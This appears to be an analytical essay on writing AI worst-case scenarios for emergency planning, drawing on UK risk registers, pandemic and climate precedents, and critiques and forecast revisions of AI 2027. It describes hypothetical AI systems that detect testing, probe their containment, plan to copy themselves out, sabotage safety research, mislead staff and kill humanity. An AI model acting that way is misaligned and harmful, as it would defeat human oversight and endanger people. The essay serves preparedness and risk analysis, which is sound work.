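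The horizon was once 20 years, according to an early fact sheet, the UK Government's *Fact Sheet 2*. Officials later cut it to two years, then in the 2023 edition of the register lengthened it to five for accidents and natural hazards, which they thought they could assess with confidence over a longer period. Malicious risks stayed at two years because they change faster. The 2026 guide keeps both horizons but gives no minimum probability. The lowest band on its chart is "<0.2%", so it is unclear whether the government still applies the old floor in the classified assessment. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) still describes a two-year horizon and a 1-in-100,000 floor for the NSRA as a whole, but that horizon is out of date for non-malicious risks.

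A two-year or five-year horizon leaves out much of what people fear from AI. In the adviser's invented distribution for the arrival of AGI, 15 percent of the probability fell in the first two years and 46 percent in the first five, so even the longer horizon would miss more than half of it. In a January 2023 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the astronomer Lord Rees argued that two years is not enough when a threat may be growing every year, as with engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

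The floor may exclude less than it seems to. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, even the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, five times the old floor. But the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly, and if most of it lies decades away, the probability for next year could be below the floor. The risks the floor does exclude could still matter a great deal. An event that has a yearly probability just under 1 in 100,000 and would kill all 69 million people in Britain has an expected toll of almost 700 deaths a year.

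A lack of evidence is probably a bigger obstacle. Under the older method, officials could set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it or its description was too specific. An AI scenario can easily fail on either ground. There is little precedent for losing control of an advanced system, and a writer who adds detail to compensate ends up with a very specific story. The alternative test for attacks helps with scenarios in which terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, but it is less clear how it would apply to an AI system that nobody had told to attack.

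In practice, the register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, while the 2026 guide lists AI as a chronic risk, which does its damage gradually over many years. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* assesses chronic risks separately and without probabilities, because officials consider the usual calculations less effective for long-running problems. Its AI entry covers biased decisions, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and an arms race between countries, but contains no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include one, and the minister responded by citing AI's classification as a chronic risk, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

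Britain's emergency planning includes AI, but only as something that makes other emergencies worse. Departments must show how chronic risks, including AI, could aggravate acute events, and the 2026 guide warns that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Officials therefore have no published scenario of a runaway AI system to test their plans against.

### Conditions, events and labels

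*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) presents three emergency scenarios for the US federal government. The one in which an AI system escapes human control begins with five assumptions: AI that can do AI research could greatly speed up progress, systems could develop dangerous capabilities, the most powerful ones could become agents with goals, research on controlling them could fall behind, and developers might be unable to tell what those goals are.

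The story starts at a company whose previous AI model had made its research two to three times faster. The new model makes it about ten times faster. Tests show that the new model has dangerous capabilities, but the company's leaders worry that a less careful competitor will overtake them, so they let the model carry out much of the company's AI research. It gets better at finding flaws in the software that contains it, and it can tell when researchers are testing it. The safety team fears that it will soon be able to copy itself to a remote data center.

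A planner can look for a way to interrupt each of these events. For example, some employees at the company are worried but don't know whom in the government to contact. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognize AI emergencies, which would be cheap and help in many other scenarios. They also suggest placing government auditors inside AI companies, who could learn about the test results without waiting for a whistleblower.

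Not every AI disaster has such a clear turning point. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps the path from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The older British method handled gradual harms by writing the worst case as an increase over a specified period. In a gradual AI scenario, the share of benefit decisions not reviewed by an official might rise from 10 to 90 percent in five years (the figures are invented). Auditors could track that share and decide in advance when to step in.

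Wasil and colleagues give their scenario no date or probability. They argue that if any of their assumptions is true, there are risks worth preparing for. That is a reasonable case for preparing in general, but the full scenario needs most of the assumptions to be true together. A reader who sees only a 10 percent chance that developers will be unable to control their agents' goals should therefore give the full scenario a probability of at most 10 percent.

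Their label for the scenarios, "merely illustrative", is sensible but easy to miss because it is in a footnote. The British government puts its warning in the introduction to its register. The Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that the scenarios are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. A fuller label would also give the probability floor, the time horizon and the purpose. It might read: "For testing the emergency response between 2027 and 2031. We think the chance of something this bad is at least 1 in 1,000. We do not expect it."

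### Planning for influenza and getting Covid-19

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The 2017 edition's worst case had up to half the population falling ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people dying. Covid-19's death toll was within that range, at about 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023, according to Lord Arbuthnot in a Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023). But the 2017 register listed newly emerging diseases separately, and projected up to 100 deaths from them. The planners had therefore not considered a huge pandemic of an unfamiliar virus.

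British officials concentrated on influenza because, as the Cabinet Office later explained, any new disease that spreads through the air was likely to resemble flu in important ways, so they assumed that a plan for one would largely work for the other. But a government can stockpile antiviral drugs for flu and expect manufacturers to adapt an existing type of vaccine, whereas Covid-19 had no proven drug or vaccine when it arrived. People without symptoms could also spread it, so isolating only the visibly ill wasn't enough. Britain needed testing and contact tracing on a very large scale and had not prepared for either.

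The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, on preparedness, was published in July 2024 and concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with one type of pandemic. It did too little to address preventing the spread of disease, or the economic and social effects of the response, and the government virtually abandoned it when Covid-19 arrived. More scenarios would not have fixed all the problems the Inquiry found, which also included a confusing set of overlapping institutions, groupthink among advisers and a failure to act on the lessons of earlier exercises.

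But the Inquiry did recommend that the UK's governments stop relying on single reasonable worst cases. It wanted them to assess a wider range of scenarios, covering different risks and the different forms each could take. It also wanted them to consider prevention, long-term risks, the combined effects of several emergencies, the people most likely to suffer, and the country's capacity to respond. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, written by engineers who had reviewed the 2019 NSRA, similarly advises planners to consider several scenarios and to give less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) warned that the government's scores for likelihood and impact could create false confidence, and that its process was biased against unlikely but very damaging risks.

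The government has partly changed its approach. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), its pandemic planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. Officials are also reviewing the NSRA's method to let it consider multiple scenarios, and will start applying the lessons in 2027, seven years after the pandemic began. The UK Health Security Agency has moved faster within its own field. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) sets out a reasonable worst case for each hazard in seven groups, including respiratory infections, diseases carried by insects and environmental hazards.

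A reasonable worst case is not always remote. The 2026 register estimates a 5 to 25 percent chance that an unknown pathogen will cause a catastrophic pandemic within five years, with up to half the population falling ill.

### Twelve terrorist attacks out of fifteen

After September 11, 2001, the US government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what the country's emergency services should be able to do. Twelve were about terrorism, including four about chemical attacks. The other three covered a hurricane, an earthquake and pandemic influenza. The Department of Homeland Security used the scenarios to draw up its Target Capabilities List, which was meant to guide federal preparedness grants.

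Mengesha and colleagues argue that this skewed the list toward terrorism and away from other threats. If planners rank equipment by how many scenarios call for it, at least four scenarios count toward gear for detecting chemicals, while only one may count toward boats for rescuing people from flooded streets. The ranking then reflects how many scenarios feature each danger, which has little to do with how often it occurs or how much harm it does.

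The skew was probably smaller than it looks from the count. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2005 that 30 of the 36 capabilities then on the list were useful in all kinds of emergencies. Including a scenario also did not guarantee that anyone was ready for it. A major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios when Hurricane Katrina struck, a few weeks after the report.

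Someone assembling AI scenarios could repeat the mistake by writing ten about engineered pandemics, where the chain of events is easiest to imagine, and only one about loss of control. Mengesha and colleagues try to avoid this in their method for working out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis. They choose three yes-or-no features in advance, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They concede that choosing the features still introduces bias, though readers can see it. Where several scenarios fit the same combination, they take the more severe one, so the collection deliberately leans toward the worst cases.

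### The high end of climate change

Climate scientists have had the opposite problem, with many people taking a worst case for the expected one. In the RCP8.5 pathway, greenhouse gases trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface by 2100. It was the highest of four pathways that researchers used for the 2014 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and it assumed no policies to limit emissions.

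Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticized the use of the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 in a 2020 *Nature* comment, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. Many studies of the effects of climate change called the scenario "business as usual", as if it were what would happen without stringent new policies. Hausfather and Peters pointed out that it requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal. It also leads to nearly 5°C of warming, while the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C.

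Scientists had a good reason to use an extreme pathway, because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. But the pathways came without probabilities, so people who had not built them had to guess how likely each one was. A wrong guess can affect policy. An economist who compares damage under RCP8.5 with damage under strict emissions cuts, and credits the cuts with the whole difference, will overstate how much they achieve. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to use more plausible pathways alongside RCP8.5 and to label it clearly as an unlikely worst case.

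Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues disagreed later in 2020, arguing that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1 percent and was also the best match up to 2050 under current and stated policies. The match with past emissions is weak evidence, since the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. The claim about 2050 is a better argument for using RCP8.5 in medium-term planning, but it doesn't make the huge increase in coal use later in the century any more likely.

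In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers have neglected the most catastrophic outcomes of climate change, including worldwide societal collapse and human extinction. They proposed studying how warming could cause mass deaths and set off wars, financial crises and political breakdown. They also defined their terms numerically. For example, they defined global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption to critical systems such as food, within years or decades.

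Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated. They agreed that such risks deserve study, but argued that climate research already relied too heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that the catastrophic risks were nevertheless plausible and neglected.

Both sides can be right, because they are mostly counting different things. Researchers can publish thousands of papers that use RCP8.5 to estimate crop yields or sea levels in 2100 without studying whether a bad harvest could start a war. Severe warming is also possible with lower emissions. The IPCC's 2021 report gave a very likely range of 2.8 to 4.6°C of warming by the end of the century for a pathway with lower emissions than the successor to RCP8.5. The top of that range is slightly above the IPCC's best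 estimate for the higher pathway, which was 4.4°C. A planner can therefore study extreme heat by assuming less extreme emissions and a strong climate response.

Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed the newest set of climate scenarios for CMIP7, the next round of international climate modeling. They judge that the emissions in the successor to RCP8.5 have become implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and emissions have grown more slowly. Their new high scenario assumes that countries weaken their existing policies. It is still severe, but its emissions are lower, at the edge of what they still consider plausible. Modelers will have to revise the severe case again as conditions change. People who write AI scenarios would have to do so far more often, because an assumption about AI can be out of date within a few months.

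### Judging an AI worst case

The author should first define the harm. "AI causes a catastrophe" is too vague to plan for, but grid operators can test their plans against "an AI system shuts down the power supply of three regions for a week". The author should also explain the choice of floor and horizon. The horizon needs to be at least as long as the slowest important preparation. If a secure laboratory for testing AI systems takes four years to build, a government that looks only two years ahead will start building it too late.

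The conditions deserve the most scrutiny. A single scenario may combine the fastest AI progress anyone thinks possible with failed safeguards and a government that takes months to notice. These are unlikely to occur together unless they are connected. A race between companies, for example, could both speed up progress and weaken safeguards. An author who relies on such a connection should explain it. The reader should also look for people in the story who could stop the disaster but don't. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the company presses on because it fears a reckless competitor. A scenario without a reason of that kind doesn't explain why nobody prevents the disaster.

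The influenza plan suggests changing one feature of the scenario and seeing whether the preparations still work. For example, a plan for an escaped AI model that depends on cloud companies switching off the computers it is using may be useless if the model is running in a country that refuses to cooperate, or if it stays on its developer's computers and misleads the staff. In that case the planners need more than one scenario, and anyone reading their scenarios should count how many cover each kind of danger.

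Finally, the reader should check where the worst-case label appears. Many people will see only the headline, the summary or a single chart, so they will miss a warning in a footnote. Even one sentence quoted in a speech should make clear that the scenario is a case to prepare for rather than an expected outcome.

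## Writing one detailed scenario, and how AI 2027 was read

*AI 2027* tells one story about the arrival of superhuman AI, and in one of its two endings almost everyone dies. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) present the central story as their best guess and say their goal is predictive accuracy, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls it a worst case. Marcus also reports that US vice president JD Vance claims to have read *AI 2027*.

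### How the authors built the story

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project. In August 2021, he published a shorter scenario covering the years to 2026. In it, he anticipated US controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason step by step in writing, all more than a year before ChatGPT. Some of his predictions were wrong, including a wave of AI-generated propaganda that never came, which the blogger and AI 2027 coauthor Scott Alexander mentions in *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten. One successful scenario is encouraging but limited evidence, because people remember the forecasters whose scenarios came true and forget the others.

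The AI 2027 team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. They then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, which are wargames in which each player takes a role and follows its incentives. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

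In the story, a fictional US company called OpenBrain builds AI agents that get steadily better at AI research. China steals one of its models in early 2027. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and by the end of the year the result is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they continue, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches to a safer design, which works.

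The AI 2027 team finished the race ending first, then added a second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, coauthor Eli Lifland says they also wanted two endings because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. They tried to write a good ending that would still work if making AI safe took longer than a pause of two or three months, but could not find one that seemed realistic.

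AI 2027 presented its story alongside forecasts of computing power, security, AI goals, the date of superhuman coding and the speed of progress after it. According to Lifland, only some of these forecasts produced the story, though a reader could easily assume that they all did. The story used the computing figures directly, but the forecasts of dates and speeds came later and mostly explained the authors' reasoning. Moving the story to 2028 would have meant rewriting a lot of it.

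When the team began writing AI 2027, Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and Alexander wrote that the rest of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. They kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and, Alexander admits, because it would have been annoying to change. Alexander suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would leave about a 20% chance of anything faster.

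A best guess can also be a fast scenario when the distribution is skewed, because the most likely year can come before the median, as it did for the adviser whose most likely year was 2029 and whose median was 2032. But few people who saw only the title could have worked that out. The race ending is also harsher than Lifland's view. He puts the chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill everyone at less than 50 percent, and recalls that many of the coauthors were close to 50 percent when they wrote it. AI 2027 is best read as a forecast of the main developments, set on a fast schedule, with a last step that many of its authors considered about as likely as not.

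### What detail does to judgment

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda to 142 students. She was 31, outspoken and bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second answer, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

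Professional forecasters make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then be suspended. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 percent and the second group's was 0.47 percent. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had to think of for themselves. AI 2027 can affect readers in the same way. Someone who can't imagine how a company would lose control of its AI may find it easier to believe after reading about the theft, the leaked memo and the committee vote, although each of these details makes the whole story less likely.

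AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* warns that people who have written out a future in detail may overestimate its chances, because it has become easier to imagine than the futures they haven't written. Psychologists call this the simulation heuristic. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter better odds than those who imagined a Ford victory.

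A third effect is that people judge an event more likely when it is split into parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler found in 1994 that people put the share of US deaths from natural causes at 58 percent on average. When the researchers asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73 percent. A scenario spells out one future and leaves all the rest under "something else", which then gets too little probability. But detail can also make estimates more accurate. More than nine in ten US deaths are from natural causes, so the more detailed question brought people closer to the truth. A detailed story could similarly help someone who had dismissed an AI takeover only because they had never thought through how one might happen.

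### Unlikely stories with likely endings

A story with ten steps, each 80 percent likely, has only an 11 percent chance of coming true in full. AI 2027 has far more than ten steps. Lifland and his co-authors accept that any specific detail is unlikely, and he recalls giving only a 10 or 20 percent chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story.

They have two good replies. One is that the steps are connected. The 11 percent is correct if 80 percent is the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened. If it is the chance of each step considered separately, multiplying assumes that the steps are independent. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance that AI research advances quickly with more computing power, and that each step has a 98 percent chance if it does and a 26 percent chance if it doesn't. Each step still has an overall chance of 80 percent, but the chance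 of all ten is now 61 percent.

Lifland believes, roughly, that the earlier AI fully automates coding, the faster it will tend to get from there to superintelligence. If AI automated coding within a year, that would suggest that it needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than many people thought. It would then probably need less to reach superintelligence as well.

The other reply is that many stories can have the same ending. The bioweapon is one of many ways an AI that already ran the economy could get rid of people, and AI 2027 treats the outcome as settled long before the AI uses the weapon. If 20 stories each have a 2 percent chance, and no two can both come true, the chance that one of them happens is 40 percent.

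But the stories may share a step. If all 20 need an AI whose goals conflict with its developers' goals, their combined chance can't be higher than the chance that such an AI is built. So the useful disagreements about AI 2027 are about the steps most bad endings share, such as whether developers can control their systems' goals. Objecting to the bioweapon or the sham treaty between the United States and China does little to change the combined chance of a bad ending.

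### Marcus on the missing alternatives

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus applies the multiplication with much lower numbers. If the dark ending needs eight things to happen and each has a 5 percent chance, the chance of all eight is about 1 in 26 billion. Marcus calls the 5 percent generous and assumes, for simplicity, that the events are independent. The result depends mostly on that assumption. If the eight events were so closely connected that they all happened or none did, the chance would be 5 percent, more than a billion times higher. Marcus also conflates the story happening late with it never happening. A late breakthrough would make the story's dates wrong, but it would not prevent the rest from happening later.

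Marcus's objection about alternatives is better. He complains that AI 2027 describes no other scenarios and doesn't estimate how likely others are. The second ending only partly answers this, because it follows the same timetable until late 2027 and so doesn't show a world in which progress takes until 2035. The supporting forecasts do give whole distributions, though few readers would have learned from the story how wide they were. Marcus calls the appendix on superhuman coding thoughtful. All three forecasts in it gave some probability to a date after 2050, and only one gave even odds by 2027.

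The AI Futures Project has largely accepted the point about coverage. *Scenario Scrutiny* calls anchoring on a single scenario perhaps the biggest risk of writing scenarios, and the group says it wants to write many, with different starting conditions and turning points. Its next large scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, recommends a course of action instead of predicting one.

The same essay lists other drawbacks. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, and it can make authors more confident while they are still confused about parts they glossed over. It also doesn't show which details they are sure of, since nobody can gracefully write that the United States nationalizes AI "with 38% probability" and then continue the story. The group's footnotes and expandable boxes help only readers who open them.

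The authors weigh these drawbacks against the benefit of finding problems as they write. In drafting a later scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause, then realized that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist. They went back and added a crash program to develop it. A vaguer proposal for an international agreement might never have included such a program.

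### Harms on modes and medians

In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the researcher Max Harms agrees with the scenario about the danger and thinks 2028 is the most likely year for people to lose control of the Earth. But Harms stresses that the mode is not the median, and that as far as Harms knows, nobody involved expected events to go as fast as the story. The gap arises because the story follows what is most likely to happen next at each point. People who plan construction or software projects this way run late, because something usually goes wrong even though no particular mishap is likely.

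An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a project has ten stages, and each has a 60 percent chance of taking three months and a 40 percent chance of taking nine, independently of the others. A story that picks the more likely duration at every stage finishes in 30 months, but the chance of that is only 0.6 percent. The most likely total is 54 months, with four stages taking nine months each.

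Harms finds AI 2027 "unrealistically smooth" for this reason. There may be a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack or a sudden change in the law, and Harms argues that such shocks can slow AI down more than they can speed it up. Adding one would make the story's general strangeness more realistic but its specific events less likely. Lifland recognizes the problem. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that it doesn't happen. Over the 33 months from the story's publication to the end of 2027, though, the chance of at least one such event is 63 percent. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more of them, though critics would then have criticized whichever ones it chose.

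Harms also predicted that people would look back on the scenario and think it had been too fast, because it left out some unlikely event that happened anyway. Harms wished the authors had said so more prominently. In November 2025, they added a note to the top of the website explaining that 2027 was their modal year and that their medians were later.

### titotal on the timeline model

The most detailed technical critique came from a computational physicist, writing as titotal, who went through the code of the timeline forecast. One of the forecast's two methods used the "time horizon" measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecast gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less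 time than the one before.

The first doubling took 4.5 months. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, an infinite number of doublings takes 4.5/(1 − 0.9) = 45 months, so this version reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years whatever the starting horizon. When someone changed the starting horizon in the published simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common arrival date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. titotal saw little evidence for this curve and objected that the original version put no uncertainty on the 10 percent figure, which had a huge influence on the result.

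Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that titotal had found some real mistakes, including a widely shared graph that did not represent a typical run of the model. They dropped one of their arguments and paid titotal $500, but kept their main conclusion. Their updated models still gave roughly a 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027, and they challenged critics to build something better. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model.

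They still disagree about the curve. Lifland argues that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must at some point be faster than exponential. This is a reasonable argument that the curve eventually goes to infinity, but it leaves open whether that happens in 2027 or 2053. Lifland concedes that the shape is very hard to set. By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) listed disagreement about the shape among the method's "huge weaknesses", and the three now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. titotal's criticism of the method has held up better than the suggestion that the whole exercise had little value.

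### Later dates, then earlier ones

The authors have revised their forecasts several times, sometimes for different milestones. One milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another is a Superhuman AI Researcher, reached when a company would rather rely solely on automated researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the authors mean by AGI, is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would be far more capable than TED-AI.

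| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | TED-AI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

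In 2025 the dates moved later because events were going more slowly than in the story and because the group was building a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on their measurable predictions had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. They later raised the estimate to about 75 percent.

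*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. METR's measurements had shown time horizons growing faster than expected, so Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also decided that an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of only one year instead of three. The change therefore came partly from his revised judgment and not only from new data. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

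The August medians don't show how uncertain the authors were. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10 percent chance of one arriving after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent dates were January 2027 and April 2030. These forecasts assumed that companies would go as fast as they technically could.

The largest change followed a METR report on Anthropic in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent 11 weeks on the study. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, and stressed that it was a guess, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed by October 2026.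 Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which implies a speedup due to AI of about 1.7 times, the same figure that the AI Futures Project uses.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Their estimates range from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest, had given only a 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group's probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent, so not all of them think it is more likely than not.

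Other people who took the METR report seriously did not go this far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives a somewhat under 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually think the obstacle comes after that, because experience in other fields is hard to collect, and the report doesn't address this obstacle.

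Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which would itself speed up progress. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with AI, but OpenAI researchers' answers about what they would give up to keep using AI imply a speedup of only about 1.3 times. These are good reasons to doubt the 1.7 figure, but weaker reasons to doubt that progress has sped up, which METR measured more directly.

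### What the November forecast supports

The new evidence supports the claim AI 2027 made in 2025 that 2027 was a plausible year. Marcus thought the story almost certainly underestimated the time left to prepare, "by years if not decades", and that AI agents able to advance AI research were very unlikely to arrive by the end of 2025. If METR's guess is even roughly right, such agents were contributing heavily to it within a year of that date. The general objection that AI always takes far longer than its enthusiasts promise looks much weaker for AI research than it did in 2025.

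The evidence does not show that the original timeline model was right. Its authors have replaced it, and the replacement did badly too. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the new model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If a Superhuman AI Researcher does arrive in 2027, the 2025 forecast will have been right about the year partly for reasons its authors no longer rely on.

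Faster AI research does not confirm the rest of the plot either. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the speedup due to AI is five months ahead of the story, but in August they had judged that events overall were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace. Both can be true because the first figure concerns a single quantity, while the second covers many predictions. Neither figure measures whether AI systems will develop hostile goals or whether a committee would vote to slow down. If someone thought the race ending was unlikely because they expected developers to keep control of their systems, METR's test scores provide little evidence about whether developers will.

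### How the press reported the changes

In January 2026, newspapers reported the later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which also ran in the Guardian, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The Independent quoted his "around 2030" and reported the uncertainty, but its headline used the phrase "doom timeline". The revised forecasts estimated when AI would automate coding and reach other levels of ability, but did not include a date for the end of humanity.

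The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had implied it was once confident in 2027, compared its old mode with a new figure of a different kind, and presented results based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's. The Irish trade site TechCentral reported that Kokotajlo and colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, which suggests a delay of about five years. But Lifland's median for a superhuman coder had already been 2030 in April 2025, and his new median for the similar Automated Coder was early 2032. Kokotajlo's new median was late 2029, before the 2030s.

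The authors are partly to blame. They acknowledge not reporting their old medians or their new mode very prominently, and their website showed Lifland's results by default, with a label that journalists missed. They have since switched the default to Kokotajlo's results. Lifland also thinks the title led people to focus on the year more than the team expected.

Coverage of the November 2026 forecast contained a different mistake. The article on 凤凰网 correctly explains that the speedup due to AI was about five months ahead of the story. But its summary line, which is all many people will see in a search result or shared link, says the predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved forward by five months, when Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about a year.

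## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

Marcus complained that AI 2027 offered no alternatives to its one story. A handful of uncertainties can combine in dozens of ways, and few people will read dozens of scenarios, so anyone who adds alternatives has to choose among them. The British government has published a method for choosing. Officials first used it in 2023, working quickly to prepare for that November's AI Safety Summit, and published the results in April 2025 as the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios*. They published a second set of scenarios in June 2026.

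### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office consulted more than 70 experts and began with a list of 27 uncertainties about the future of AI. It grouped these into five "critical uncertainties": how capable AI systems become, who controls and can use them, how safe they are, how widely people use them, and how well countries cooperate.

The Government Office for Science then gave each of the five uncertainties two extreme outcomes for 2030. For capability, these ranged from AI systems that only respond to requests, with a person overseeing them, to an early form of AGI that improves itself and sets its own goals. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each make 32 combinations. The Office admitted that the extremes were unrealistically simple, but it used them to narrow the scenarios to a manageable number and put the detail back when it wrote the stories.

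The team next checked each outcome against every other and threw out combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted on these to help pick a final five meant to be diverse and interesting.

Foresight specialists call this kind of checking morphological analysis. The analyst lists the variables and their possible values, then looks for pairs of values that can't occur together. Ruling out one pair removes every combination that contains it. The grid below uses three uncertainties from the second set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The verdicts are illustrative.

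| Capability | Adoption | Jobs lost to AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Few | Keep |
| Low | Low | Many | Strike out |
| Low | High | Few | Keep |
| Low | High | Many | Debatable |
| High | Low | Few | Keep |
| High | Low | Many | Strike out |
| High | High | Few | Keep |
| High | High | Many | Keep |

Employers can't replace many workers with AI that they hardly use, so heavy job losses don't fit with low adoption. Ruling out that pair removes two of the eight rows. With five variables, it would remove eight of the 32 combinations, and ruling out four pairs can reduce the 32 to 13.

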